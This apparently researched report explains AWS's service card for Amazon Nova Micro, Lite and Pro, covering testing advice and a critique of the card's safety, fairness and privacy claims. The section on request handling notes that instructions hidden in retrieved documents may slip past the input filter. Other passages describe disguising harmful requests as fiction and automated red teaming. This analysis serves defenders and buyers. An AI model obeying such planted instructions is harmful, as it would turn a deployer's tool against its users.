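# The AWS AI Service Card for Amazon Nova Micro, Lite and Pro

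## What the card is and which Amazon document answers which question

Amazon Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova Pro are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that customers can prompt or adapt for many tasks. Amazon (2024) introduced them at its re:Invent conference in December 2024. It sells access to them through Amazon Bedrock, a service from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers businesses models from Amazon and other developers. A customer sends a prompt, and the model returns text called a completion. AWS published a service card for the three models the same month. The card is a public document for business customers that covers what the models are for, where they fall short, how Amazon designed and tested them, and how to deploy them.

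Micro accepts only text. AWS's *Nova Micro*, the model's page in the Bedrock documentation, lists a context window (the amount of material the model can process at once) of 128K tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AWS recommends Micro for quick, cheap jobs such as summarization, translation and classification. Lite and Pro also accept images and video, and AWS's *Nova Lite* and *Nova Pro* both list a window of 300K tokens. Lite is the low-cost choice for analysing documents and answering questions about images, while AWS markets Pro as a balance of accuracy, speed and cost. None of the three accepts speech, and all three produce only text. Oddly, Lite's page lists a maximum output of 10K tokens, while the pages for Micro and Pro list 5K, so a customer who needs long completions should check the limit with a test call.

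### The format of a service card

AWS (2022) launched AI Service Cards on November 30, 2022, before it released the Nova models. The first cards covered three narrow services: face matching in Rekognition, identity document reading in Textract, and batch transcription of US English in Transcribe. On its machine learning blog, AWS presented the cards as a complement to its developer guides, which describe what a service's features do.

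AWS writes its service cards for customers. The cards for Nova Canvas (Amazon's image generator), Nova Reel (its video generator) and Nova 2 Lite all open with the same paragraph, in which AWS recommends that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each intended use. A card is therefore advice for someone who is about to build an application and still has testing to do, and it doesn't certify that the model suits a given job.

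AWS organises the cards by what it calls dimensions of responsible AI. The 2022 announcement listed fairness and bias, robustness, explainability, governance, transparency, privacy and security. By December 2024, when AWS (2024) announced the Nova cards, the list also included safety, controllability and veracity. AWS probably added these because generative models, unlike face matchers, can write malware or invent court cases.

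The best guide to the current format is AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a card that AWS announced together with the one for Micro, Lite and Pro, here in the version current as of July 2, 2025. Its glossary defines the eight dimensions roughly as follows:

- Controllability: steering and monitoring how the system behaves.
- Safety: preventing harmful output and misuse.
- Fairness: considering how the system affects different groups of stakeholders.
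- Explainability: understanding and evaluating what the system puts out.
- Veracity and robustness: getting correct outputs, even when the input is unexpected or hostile.
- Privacy and security: obtaining, using and protecting data and models appropriately.
- Transparency: letting people make informed choices about how they deal with an AI system.
- Governance: building good practice into the AI supply chain, for providers and deployers alike.

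None of these headings sets a threshold that a model could pass or fail, so "fairness" for a particular model means whatever AWS reports under that heading.

The Canvas card is 19 pages long. It begins with an overview of what the model does and which channels the card covers, the Bedrock console and the Bedrock API. Some of the content does not apply to nova.amazon.com, the public site where individuals can try Nova models. The overview also defines effectiveness, AWS's measure of quality, as the share of a customer's own test inputs for which the model returns a result that a skilled human evaluator would accept.

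The next six pages or so cover intended uses and limitations. AWS lists the model's capabilities, then works at length through the example of a brand that wants images for an advertising campaign. It names the business goal and the stakeholders, breaks the work into six steps, describes how the inputs may vary, and ranks the possible errors from most to least harmful, starting with an image that misrepresents the product and ending with a misread instruction. The limitations follow under short headings. Some are facts a buyer needs early, such as that Canvas supports only English prompts and that customers cannot configure or turn off its safety filters.

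The design section is the longest, at about eight pages and fourteen headings. Ten of the headings are the dimensions, with the two pairs split up. The other four are machine learning, performance expectations, test-driven methodology and intellectual property. The section mixes very different kinds of statements. Under safety, for example, it states AWS's aims, notes how AWS and its customers divide responsibility, and reports that Canvas blocks 98.8% of the harmful prompts in a proprietary set of about 3,000. AWS describes the results in the card as examples that illustrate its method, so it may have run tests that the card doesn't report and may have picked a good figure from many.

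The next two pages give deployment advice in seven points, from setting criteria for an acceptable result to retesting when AWS updates the model. The document ends with a page of links and the glossary.

Much of this carries over to the card for the text models, judging by Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (November 4, 2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire on AI risk. Several answers follow the Canvas card nearly word for word, with the text models in place of Canvas. One even contains the phrase "In this service card", which makes sense only if someone at Amazon pasted the passage from a card. AWS promises examples of test results in the Canvas card, but an overview of the methodology in the pasted passage. This small difference hints that the card for the text models has fewer numbers, though a single sentence is weak evidence.

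The card text described here therefore comes from the Canvas card of July 2025 and the passages in the G7 report of November 2025. Neither is the December 2024 text for Micro, Lite and Pro, so it would be inaccurate to attribute their wording or figures to that text.

### Which document to open

Amazon uses the term "model card" for three kinds of document on the Nova models, so someone told to read "the model card" for Nova Pro could reasonably open any of them. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), subtitled "Technical Report and Model Card", covers benchmark results and has a section on responsible AI. The Bedrock documentation has a specification sheet for each model, with the words "model card" in the page's address. Each of these pages links to the service card under the label "model/service card".

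The specification sheets list the regions where each model is available and where requests can be routed. This would matter to a German company that wants to run Nova Micro from the Frankfurt region and has promised its clients that data will stay in Germany. The Micro page lists Frankfurt as available only through cross-region routing, which can send requests to Frankfurt, Stockholm, Ireland or Paris, so the company can't use this plan and keep its promise. A service card in the Canvas format has no list of regions and would not have revealed the problem.

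AWS maintains a Nova user guide for developers, with specification tables and instructions for prompting and customization. Amazon's evaluations under its Frontier Model Safety Framework are for readers concerned with severe risks. The framework names capability thresholds and requires extra safeguards before Amazon deploys a model that reaches one. The G7 report links to one of these evaluations, which covers the larger Nova Premier.

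| If the question is | Open | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for, where does it fall short, and how should we deploy it? | The service card | Intended uses, limitations, design choices by dimension, deployment advice |
| How well does it score against other models? | The technical report and model card from Amazon | Benchmark results and a responsible-AI section |
| Can we run it in our region, how long may a prompt be, and is AWS about to retire it? | The Bedrock model pages from AWS | Specifications, regions, lifecycle status, sample code, a link to the service card |
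| How do we prompt it or adapt it? | The Nova user guide from AWS | Instructions, specification tables, a page on responsible use |
| Could it help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack? | The safety-framework evaluation | Tests of Nova Premier against Amazon's capability thresholds |

These documents overlap in places. The user guide's page on responsible use lists categories of harmful content, from child abuse material to malware, and then gives recommendations. The first recommendation, on appropriateness for use, begins almost exactly like the matching entry in the Canvas card.

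Amazon's references to its own documents can lead to less detail than a reader might expect. One question in the G7 questionnaire asks whether a company provides information about the sources of its training data. Amazon answers yes and refers the reader to its service cards and technical documentation. The Canvas card covers this in part of one sentence, which lists licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate. Another question asks how the company shares information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and Amazon refers to the "Security" section of the Nova cards. In the Canvas card, that section covers encryption, access control and logging, but not sharing incidents. The section for the text models may be fuller, but a reader who follows such a reference should expect only a paragraph or so.

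### Versions of the card and the status of the models

AWS announced the card on December 4, 2024, in *Announcing new AWS AI Service Cards to advance responsible generative AI* (AWS News, 2024), along with cards for Nova Canvas, Nova Reel, Titan Image Generator and Titan Text Embeddings. The Bedrock pages give December 5 as the launch date for Micro, Lite and Pro, so customers had the card more or less from launch.

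AWS updates its cards in place. It warned in the announcement that the cards would evolve, and the Canvas card had a new "current as of" date within seven months. For the text models, the main change concerns Nova Premier, which AWS released in April 2025. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) gives its context window as one million tokens. Amazon (2025) published a separate technical report for Premier on April 30, 2025, as an addendum to the first.

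Nova Premier seems not to have its own service card. In the G7 report, Amazon refers to a single card for "Amazon Nova Micro, Lite, Pro, and Premier", and the link leads to the old address, which still names only Micro, Lite and Pro. AWS must have extended the card before the G7 report, which doesn't give the date of the change. Because the page can change while its address stays the same, anyone who relies on the card for a procurement decision or an audit should save a copy and note the "current as of" date.

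The models are still in service. AWS sorts models on Bedrock into three states, which it defines in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the policy for models that it launched before September 7, 2026:

- Active: the provider is still working on this version.
- Legacy: retirement is coming, with at least six months' notice. New customers cannot start using the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity.
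- End-of-Life: requests to the model fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

The Bedrock pages list Micro, Lite and Pro as Active, and in early November 2026 none of them appeared in AWS's tables of models it had retired or planned to retire. AWS had promised to keep them until at least early December 2025, but that date has passed. Customers are now protected by the notice period. If AWS moved Nova Pro to Legacy in December 2026, it could retire the model in June 2027 at the earliest.

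AWS retired Nova Sonic, its speech model, on September 14, 2026, and Nova Canvas and Nova Reel on September 30. The July 2025 Canvas card therefore describes a model that customers can no longer call, but it still shows the format of a service card.

Premier's status is less clear. An earlier AWS schedule shows that AWS moved it to Legacy on March 13, 2026, and eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* gave September 14 as its last day. But Premier is missing from the November list of retired models. Its Bedrock page, AWS's *Nova Premier*, lists an end-of-life date of September 14, 2026, while another line on the page rules out any end before October 31, 2026. The page also gives a launch date of October 31, 2025, six months after the actual release. Most likely AWS has retired the model and not corrected the page. Customers who need to be sure can check the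 model's state through the Bedrock API, as AWS recommends.

eWeek's article, which relays a Business Insider report of July 28, 2026, ties the retirements to a wider change: Amazon is scaling back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model. The article names Premier, Nova 2 Omni, Canvas and Reel as affected, and does not name Micro, Lite or Pro among them.

AWS is encouraging customers to move to Nova 2. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reproduces an AWS post from March 2026 that recommends Nova 2 Lite as a direct upgrade for users of the original Nova Lite, since it accepts the same kinds of input. The post advises Nova Pro users to test their workloads on Nova 2 Lite with extended thinking switched on before they migrate. Customers who move to Nova 2 Lite will need its separate service card, AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*.

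## Deciding whether a use is suitable, testing it and deploying it

AWS advises customers to define the use, check it against the model's limits, measure how often the output is acceptable, and then deploy. Two AWS service cards for text models set out this advice in full. *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (2025) describes a model from the generation before Nova, as it stood on May 7, 2024, and the Nova 2 Lite card dates from December 2, 2025. The card for Micro, Lite and Pro came out between them, so it very probably contains the same advice where the other two agree almost word for word. The user guide for the first Nova models directly confirms some of this advice.

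### Defining the use

In both cards, AWS asks customers to settle at least six things before they judge whether a model suits a job:

- the business problem
- the people with a stake in the problem or the deployment
- the workflow, including where the model and human oversight fit in
- the main inputs and outputs
- the variation to expect in the inputs
- the possible errors, and how much each would matter

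AWS lists the same six in the Canvas card. It distinguishes intrinsic variation, which should change the output, from confounding variation, which shouldn't. Whether a question concerns a cat or a dog is intrinsic variation, while the difference between "a jumping cat" and "the jumping cat" is confounding.

AWS's worked example is an online product catalogue. Suppliers submit lists of features, the operator uses the model to turn each list into a paragraph, and readers respond through purchases, returns and reviews. Readers want short, accurate and unembellished descriptions, while suppliers want fair ones. Some suppliers will misspell words, exaggerate or use unexplained abbreviations. The errors to watch for are wrong facts, harmful language, missing information and poor writing. AWS ranks them in that order in the Titan card but leaves the ranking to the customer in the Nova 2 Lite card.

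A company that skips this step and just decides to "use Nova for customer support" will probably test the model on clearly written questions from its own staff. After launch, it will find that customers paste in half a receipt and ask three questions at once. It will also have no agreed basis for deciding whether a wrong refund amount is worse than a curt reply.

### Checking the limits

In both cards, AWS states that it did not design the model to give opinions or advice in fields such as medicine, law and finance, but it does not ban this use. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) classes such advice as a consequential decision, alongside medical diagnosis, hiring and lending. Customers who use AI for these decisions must evaluate the risks and add human oversight, testing and other safeguards. AWS repeats the requirement for consequential decisions on the responsible-use page of the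 Nova user guide but doesn't mention professional advice there. A clinic could reasonably use Nova Pro to draft appointment letters for staff to check, but using it in a chatbot that tells patients what dose to take would be a misuse, and the clinic would be responsible for any harm.

The language limit is easier to miss. AWS's *What is Amazon Nova?*, the opening page of the user guide, lists more than 200 supported languages for Micro, Lite and Pro, but AWS optimised the models for only 15: English, French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Hindi, Simplified Chinese, Korean and Japanese. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS lists the same 15 and states that it intends the model's guardrails for those languages only. It would be prudent to assume the same of the older models. A company that tests in English and launches in Polish may get fluent Polish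 with weaker safeguards, which its English test would not reveal.

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. AWS lists it as October 2024 on the Bedrock pages for Micro and Pro, so in December 2026 both models lack more than two years of prices, laws and product releases. AWS also warns that the training data leaves out some dialects, cultures, places and periods, and it does not consider a model a knowledge base.

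Wrong answers can also be fluent. In the Titan card, AWS gives the example of asking how many integers are bigger than -1 and smaller than -10. There are none, but the model may answer eight. It may also describe a Swedish artist when asked about a person whose name AWS made up. These examples are from Titan, but AWS also warns of inaccurate output in the Nova user guide. A customer who checks only whether answers read well will miss such errors.

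Finally, small changes to a prompt, or even to the order of the examples in it, can change the completion. AWS's *Improve Amazon Nova migration performance with data-aware prompt optimization* (2025) reports that accuracy on a summarisation task rose from 77.75% to 87.75% with optimised prompts. A customer who tests only one prompt may therefore reject a model that would have worked with another, or overrate the model if the prompt was carefully phrased. AWS's robustness score counts a model as correct on a prompt only if the model is also correct on every slight rewording. Customers can score their own tests the same way.

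Customers who handle violent or other sensitive material should also check early whether the models' filters block it. But AWS lets approved businesses adjust some content moderation settings in Lite and Pro (*Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025).

### Measuring effectiveness

AWS measures quality as effectiveness, which depends on what the evaluator requires of a completion. The Nova 2 Lite card has four criteria: the completion doesn't contradict the facts in the prompt, contains nothing toxic or unsafe, includes all key product information, and is coherent and organised. The product information criterion makes sense only for something like a catalogue, and AWS seems to have put the criteria for its example into the general definition. The Titan card's definition suits other uses better. Under it, a completion must be well written, follow the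 instructions, and meet the evaluator's standards of safety, fairness and so on. A law firm that summarises contracts could start from the Titan definition and add that every summary must give the parties, dates and termination terms.

AWS's sample prompt for the catalogue lists the features of a box of Amazon Basics trash bags and asks for a short description. The completion covers the capacity, count, colour, size and drawstring in three sentences, and AWS finds that it meets all four criteria. A strict judge might disagree, because the completion calls the bags "a great option" and AWS says the catalogue's readers want unembellished text.

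The Titan card has the same prompt as this example and, word for word, the same completion. AWS almost certainly copied an older model's output into the Nova 2 Lite card, so the example isn't evidence of how well Nova writes, either.

After experimenting in the Bedrock console, the customer should fix its own measure, run a larger test, and collect several human judgements per prompt. AWS doesn't suggest how large the test should be, so consider an invented case. A catalogue operator needs 95% of its descriptions to be acceptable. It generates 400, and judges accept 372, or 93%. Another 400 would give a slightly different result, and a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the underlying rate, shows how much this matters:

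(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share accepted (0.93), n is the number of completions (400), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 90.1% to 95.1%.

The operator's 95% target falls just inside the interval, so the model could still be good enough. But the best estimate is that it falls short, and the operator shouldn't launch on this result. For the whole interval to lie above 95%, judges would have to accept at least 389 of the 400 completions. A bigger test would also help by narrowing the interval. If the rate stayed at 93% over 1,000 completions, the interval would be about 91.2% to 94.4%, and the operator would know that it needs a better prompt or model. It should test any new prompt on fresh inputs, since a prompt tuned on the original 400 may work better on those than on others.

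Using several judges per completion reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose the true acceptance rate is 93% and each judge errs on 5% of both acceptable and unacceptable completions. A single judge would accept 88.7% on average, while a majority vote of three would accept about 92.4% if their errors were independent. Disagreements are also useful because they expose gaps in the criteria, as when judges split over "a great option". However, three judgements on each of 400 completions still give a sample of 400, so a confidence interval based on 1,200 would be too narrow.

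The operator should also look at the 28 failures one by one. If most are clumsy sentences, an editor can fix them, but 28 wrong dimensions would lead to returns and refunds.

Bedrock has tools for this kind of test. AWS's *Considerations for addressing the core dimensions of responsible AI* (2024) explains that either AWS or the customer can supply the human judges, but the customer must supply the dataset. According to the user guide, Bedrock's evaluation feature evaluates only text for Lite and Pro, so a customer who sends them images needs another way to test how they handle those images.

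Automated judges are cheaper than human ones. AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro* gives prompts for using Micro to grade completions, for example on a five-point scale for logical coherence. AWS's *Real-world reasoning* (2025) uses another model, gpt-oss-20b, to score five Nova models on eight qualities, from factual accuracy to empathy, across five customer-support scenarios. AWS overstates the case by calling this scoring unbiased, because a model can favour certain styles of answer, just as a person can. Five scenarios are also very few. Even if a model answered all five acceptably, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of acceptable answers would extend down to about 57%. AWS warns in the Titan card that automated tests don't always correlate well with human assessment. A sensible compromise is to have people judge a few hundred completions and check that the automated judge mostly agrees with them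 before using it to grade the rest.

### Deploying the model

For deployment, AWS recommends that customers set written criteria for which inputs and outputs they will permit and when people should use their own judgement. In the Titan card, AWS also advises choosing the smallest model that is effective enough. For text, this means trying Micro before paying for Lite or Pro.

Two settings control how much the output varies. Temperature runs from 0 to 1 in both cards. At 0, the same prompt gives nearly the same completion each time, while at 1 the completions can differ widely. Top p, which runs from 0.1 to 1, excludes unlikely tokens. If the four candidates for the next token have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top p of 0.8 leaves only the first two. A catalogue probably needs a low temperature. The customer should test with the settings it will use in production. Otherwise, its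 effectiveness score will be for a different configuration.

AWS suggests prompt templates, which fix the wording that worked best and leave gaps for the details of each case. If every employee writes a new prompt instead, the company's test score doesn't apply to those prompts.

For recent or proprietary information, AWS recommends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in the customer's documents and adds them to the prompt. Without it, a bank's chatbot might quote fees from 2024. RAG reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In AWS's tests of Titan Text Premier with RAG, 85% of answers were correct and 89% of citations were accurate. The user guide lists Pro as compatible with Knowledge Bases, Bedrock's tool for RAG, but Pro's Bedrock page lists the feature as unsupported, so customers should try it before they design a product around it.

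Customers can also fine-tune all three models, which means training them further on their own labelled examples. AWS uses a method that it says minimises damage to the model's safeguards and other abilities, but it still tells customers to test afterwards. These tests should include harmful requests and ordinary tasks other than the one the model was fine-tuned for. A company that retests only its own task could find that the model writes better catalogue entries and not notice that it has become easier to abuse.

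AWS advises human review, where appropriate, of decisions that affect a person's rights or access to essential services. Without review, a plausible-sounding error by the model could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. The reviewer also needs the source documents and enough time to check them, because someone who sees only the model's confident summary will have little reason to question it.

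Testing has to continue after launch because both the inputs and the model can change. A shop that expands into a new country may start to receive prompts in another language, and its old test score will no longer apply. AWS promises customers notice of new model versions and time to migrate, and advises them to retest on each version. *Migrate your prompts to new models and optimize them on Amazon Bedrock* (AWS, 2026) lists "regression blindness" among the problems that arise when moving prompts between models is slow or manual. An average can hide a regression, because a new model that also passes 372 of the operator's 400 test prompts may have fixed 20 old failures and introduced 20 new ones. The operator should therefore compare the two models prompt by prompt.

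AWS is now steering Nova customers towards Nova 2, but migration isn't automatic. Under its lifecycle policy, AWS stops new fine-tuning jobs once a model enters the Legacy state, and may raise the price after the model has been in that state for at least three months. A customer who waits for the retirement notice may have to test a replacement in a hurry while paying more for the old model.

### Who should do the testing

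In the user guide, AWS calls safety "a shared responsibility" between itself and its customers. It leaves much of the testing to customers, mainly arguing that only they know which prompts and answers represent their use. AWS gives the example of two applications that email meeting summaries. One works from an automatic transcript, so it has to handle transcription errors and stray conversation. The other works from notes that participants type, which may contain typos or contradict each other. The same model will make different mistakes in each, and no score that AWS could publish would be right for both, which is a good reason for customers to do their own tests.

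AWS discloses little about its training data and its own tests. It names the training data only by broad class, so a customer can't look up whether the model learned from much text in its field or dialect. Many of the test sets are proprietary, so a customer can't check whether the prompts resemble its own. AWS has published a summary of the training data for Nova 2 Lite. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, graded that summary C+ on both of its scales. Under the Responsible AI Policy, though, customers must tell AWS about their intended uses on request, and they and their end users are responsible for every decision based on the output.

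The missing information matters most for rare failures. If a model produces something seriously harmful once in 1,000 completions, a test of 400 has about a 67% chance of missing it. A business that generates 100,000 completions a month would have around 100 such failures in that time. Few customers have the resources to run a test large enough to find them, whereas AWS can run large tests and hire specialists to attack the model. Customers are the right people to measure common errors in their own work, but for rare ones they depend on AWS's tests, which they can't inspect. In the G7 report, Amazon says that it gives enterprise customers more detail about its risk management directly, so a customer with a high-stakes use should ask for the relevant test results before signing a contract.

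## Reading the safety, fairness and privacy statements

Customers depend on AWS's own tests for rare, serious failures, so the wording of its safety statements matters. Some statements give a measured rate, while others give only an aim. It also matters whether a statement is about the model or the filters around it.

### How the system handles a request

In the G7 report, Amazon describes six steps for Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier. Suppose a user asks an insurer's chatbot whether a policy covers a burst pipe:

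1. The insurer's application sends the question through the Bedrock API.
2. A runtime filter checks the prompt against AWS's goals for safety, fairness and so on.
3. If the insurer has set up retrieval, the system adds passages from the policy documents to the prompt.
4. The model generates a completion.
5. Another runtime filter checks the completion.
6. The system returns the answer.

AWS lists nearly the same steps in the Titan and Nova 2 Lite cards, so the December 2024 card almost certainly has them too.

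In this order, retrieved text joins the prompt after the first filter has run. If someone hides an instruction to the model in a document that the chatbot retrieves, the first filter may never check it. The model's training and the second filter would then be the only protection, unless AWS runs a further check that it doesn't list. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS says that customers who build agents should filter any uncontrolled content the agents take in. Customers of the older models would be wise to do the same.

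Amazon also describes the controls it applies during training. It first trains the model on curated data, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train it on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and Amazon trains a second model to predict their preferences. It then trains the main model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Finally, Amazon tunes the filters, including ones for profanity and private information.

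Amazon can change a filter faster than it can retrain a model, which makes filters useful against newly discovered attacks. But a filter change could also cause a working prompt to fail, even though the model version is the same. When this happens, the Nova user guide recommends checking the prompt against the list of moderated content and rewording the prompt. AWS also warns customers to watch any input that their users control, including images.

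### The harmlessness figure

The main safety figure is an average of over 90% safe responses to about 2,400 private prompts designed to elicit harmful content, such as self-harm, violence and animal abuse. It appears in the *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of an assessment of AI developers' disclosures by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

Stanford CRFM's report attributes the figure to the "Amazon Nova Premier Service Card". Premier seems not to have its own card, so this is probably the one it shares with Micro, Lite and Pro. The wording supports this, because the average is for "Amazon Nova FMs" (foundation models), not for Premier alone. However, AWS may have added the figure when it extended the card to Premier, so it is safer to cite it as a 2025 figure for the family than as a December 2024 figure for the original three models.

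A rate just above 90% on 2,400 prompts allows up to about 240 unsafe responses. Chance variation is a minor concern with so many prompts, because the 95% Wilson interval around 90% runs only from about 88.7% to 91.1%. The bigger problem is that an average can hide large differences between models or types of harm. If it covers four models equally, three could score 96% and the fourth only 72%, with 672 unsafe responses. If the prompts covered ten types of harm in equal numbers, a model could fail almost every prompt about self-harm and still score 90% overall. The figure comes with no breakdown by model, language or type of harm that would rule out either case.

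The figure also comes from prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, so it isn't the share of ordinary responses that will be unsafe. Suppose a business handles 100,000 prompts a month and one in 1,000 resembles AWS's test prompts. At a 10% failure rate, those 100 prompts would produce about ten unsafe responses a month. A public chatbot for teenagers would probably attract far more of these prompts than an internal tool for reading invoices.

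A model could score 100% on this test by refusing everything, so a customer also needs to know how often it refuses harmless requests. In the Titan card, AWS reports that 0.68% of responses were harmful and that the model wrongly refused 2.1% of harmless prompts. The 0.68% figure doesn't show that Titan was much safer than Nova, because the Titan test mixed harmless and hostile prompts in proportions AWS doesn't give. If only a tenth of the prompts were hostile, 0.68% overall would mean harmful responses to 6.8% of the hostile ones.

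Stanford CRFM notes that Amazon doesn't release the prompts or code for its risk evaluations, so nobody outside Amazon can repeat the Nova test. Amazon also doesn't publish results from before and after it applied its safeguards, so a customer can't tell how much of the 90% comes from the model's training and how much from the filters.

It is also unclear how well the prompts represent determined attackers. Amazon's technical report on the Nova models distinguishes fixed test sets, in which users state their harmful aims openly, from red teaming, in which testers disguise them. If most of the 2,400 prompts state their aims openly, the models could do considerably worse against someone who disguises a request for malware as a scene in a novel.

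### Weapons risks and red teaming

The Titan and Nova 2 Lite cards contain almost the same sentence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In it, AWS compares the model with internet searches, science articles and paid experts, and reports "no indications" that the model increases access to information about such threats. The card for Micro, Lite and Pro very probably has this sentence too.

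AWS's statement that it saw no indications is weaker than a reported test because it doesn't tell the reader how hard AWS looked. A team could write the same thing after asking a model five questions or after spending six months on it. AWS also doesn't define what would have counted as an indication.

The comparison with paid experts makes the statement even weaker. An expert can tell a client almost anything that a model can, so even a very dangerous model might not "increase access" by this standard. Such a model could still greatly help someone who can't afford an expert or couldn't hire one without arousing suspicion. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has a more useful standard. Its CBRN threshold, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, is whether a model gives a non-expert material help beyond "other publicly available research or tools".

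Unlike the sentence in the cards, benchmark scores are evidence that a reader can check and dispute. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) compares Nova Pro with two later Nova models on automated benchmarks, including ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, which concern laboratory protocols, and VCT, a virology test. A biosecurity specialist can compare Pro's scores with those of other models, or object that the benchmarks miss something important. The scores can't prove that Pro is harmless, and Amazon published them more than a year after the model's launch.

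Amazon did more testing than that sentence conveys. Its technical report describes red teaming by its own staff, outside specialists and an automated system. The automated system starts with prompts that people have flagged as likely to cause violations, uses a language model to write variations, and builds the next round from those that succeed. The outside specialists tested for general harms such as hate speech and extremism, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some specialists asked the models scientific questions, and others ran planning exercises.

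The report describes at some length who did this work and how, which establishes that Amazon made a serious effort. It does not give the attacks' success rate, so readers cannot judge how well the models resisted them.

Stanford CRFM's report names the outside evaluators for Premier, including ActiveFence, Deloitte, Nemesys Insights, the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Amazon discloses that it pays them but doesn't disclose the terms of the work, so readers can't tell whether an evaluator would be free to publish an alarming finding.

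AWS did give a red-teaming figure for Titan, reporting that each round of testing and fixes reduced "highly undesired completions" by 3.5% on average. Even that figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate. If each round removed 3.5% of the remaining failures, ten rounds would still leave about 70% of them.

### Child safety and abuse detection

AWS describes its child safety safeguards but gives no success rate for them. The Nova 2 Lite card says that Bedrock checks users' images with hash matching or classifiers. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images, so it can miss new material. A classifier can catch new images but makes more mistakes. If Bedrock detects apparent abuse material, it blocks the request and may report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

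The same system presumably covers images that customers send to Lite and Pro, since it is part of Bedrock rather than of one model. Micro doesn't accept images, so its relevant protections are its training and the text filters. AWS says it tests Nova 2 Lite for inappropriate content related to children, but gives no results. Amazon also included child abuse material in the list of risks it gave Stanford for Premier, again without a figure.

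The Titan and Nova 2 Lite cards both state that Bedrock runs automated abuse detection to help prevent misuse. Neither card reports how much abuse the detection catches, so a company that relies on it to meet a legal duty should ask AWS to confirm in writing what it covers for the model the company uses.

### Fairness, truthfulness and robustness

Fairness can mean at least two things here: that the model doesn't produce prejudiced content, and that it works equally well for different people. The user guide for the first Nova models addresses the first meaning by listing discrimination, stereotyping and demographic bias among the content that AWS moderates. A recruiter who uses Nova Pro to summarise job applications needs both kinds of fairness, because a model that refuses to write a joke about women engineers might still describe women's careers less favourably than men's.

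AWS seems to have published no figures for the first Nova models on either meaning of fairness. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it reported no quantitative benchmarks for Nova Premier's fairness, robustness or privacy. AWS does report a fairness figure for Nova 2 Lite, but only for the first meaning.

AWS gave more detail for Titan. It reports that Titan answered 91% of questions correctly on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which covers nine attributes such as age, disability and religion, and had a bias score of 4.6% on ambiguous questions. The score runs from -100% to 100%. Zero is neutral, and a positive score means that the model's answers lean towards stereotypes, such as answering "girl" when asked who is bad at maths. Titan therefore leaned slightly towards the stereotypes. According to its technical report, Amazon used several public bias and toxicity benchmarks while developing the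 Nova models, but the report doesn't include the scores. An outsider could run those benchmarks, or BBQ, which is also public, on Nova Pro through Bedrock.

On truthfulness, AWS claims in both the Titan and Nova 2 Lite cards that the models "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology. Almost any result could fit this description. In the Titan card, AWS adds that the model answered 90% of the questions in BoolQ correctly. BoolQ has about 16,000 yes/no questions, so random guessing would score around 50%.

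The technical report has better evidence on truthfulness for the Nova models. On a public test of answering questions from retrieved web pages, Pro was right about half the time, while Lite and Micro were each right a little over 40% of the time. AWS reported 85% for Titan with retrieval, but it used different datasets, so the scores don't show that the older model was more truthful. The Nova dataset may have been much harder.

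Customers likewise have AWS's method for scoring robustness but no scores for Micro, Lite and Pro. Titan scored 0.80 on a question-answering dataset and 0.96 on film reviews. Such scores understate how often a model answers correctly, because one failed rewording fails the whole prompt. For example, a model that is right 96% of the time on each of five versions would get all five right only about 82% of the time, if its errors were independent.

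### Privacy

AWS's privacy statements include a promise about its own conduct and a claim about the model. AWS promises that Bedrock doesn't store or review prompts and completions, share them with other customers or Bedrock partners, or use them to train its models. The user guide refers customers to section 50.3 of the AWS service terms for more information. A benchmark can't show what AWS does with the data, so a customer should read the contract and, if the data is sensitive, ask for audit evidence.

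The privacy promise covers Bedrock but not every way of using Nova. On the public site, nova.amazon.com, Amazon keeps users' interactions and uses them to develop its services, including AI models, according to Amazon disclosures quoted by Stanford CRFM. An employee who tests Nova's summaries by pasting a confidential contract into the public site gives Amazon a permission that the employer withheld on Bedrock. Even on Bedrock, there is an exception for suspected child abuse images. AWS states that no human reviews inputs as part of abuse detection, but a report to an authority would presumably contain some information about the request.

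AWS says it designed the models to avoid answering prompts that seem to ask for private information, but it gives no success rate. The models may well have learned some personal details, because Amazon removes or de-identifies only "certain types" of personal data in the training set, and does so "when feasible". Anyone who suspects that a completion contains their private information can contact AWS, but that helps only after the information has come out.

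A customer's own documents are a separate risk. If a staff chatbot can retrieve everyone's salary, the company should limit what it can retrieve for each user rather than rely on a filter to block salaries that the user has no right to see.

### Changing the filters

Since October 21, 2025, AWS has let approved customers adjust the moderation of Lite and Pro in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. The announcement doesn't extend the option to Micro. AWS intends it for businesses that have to process or generate sensitive material. For example, a broadcaster cataloguing war footage or a security firm analysing malware might need it.

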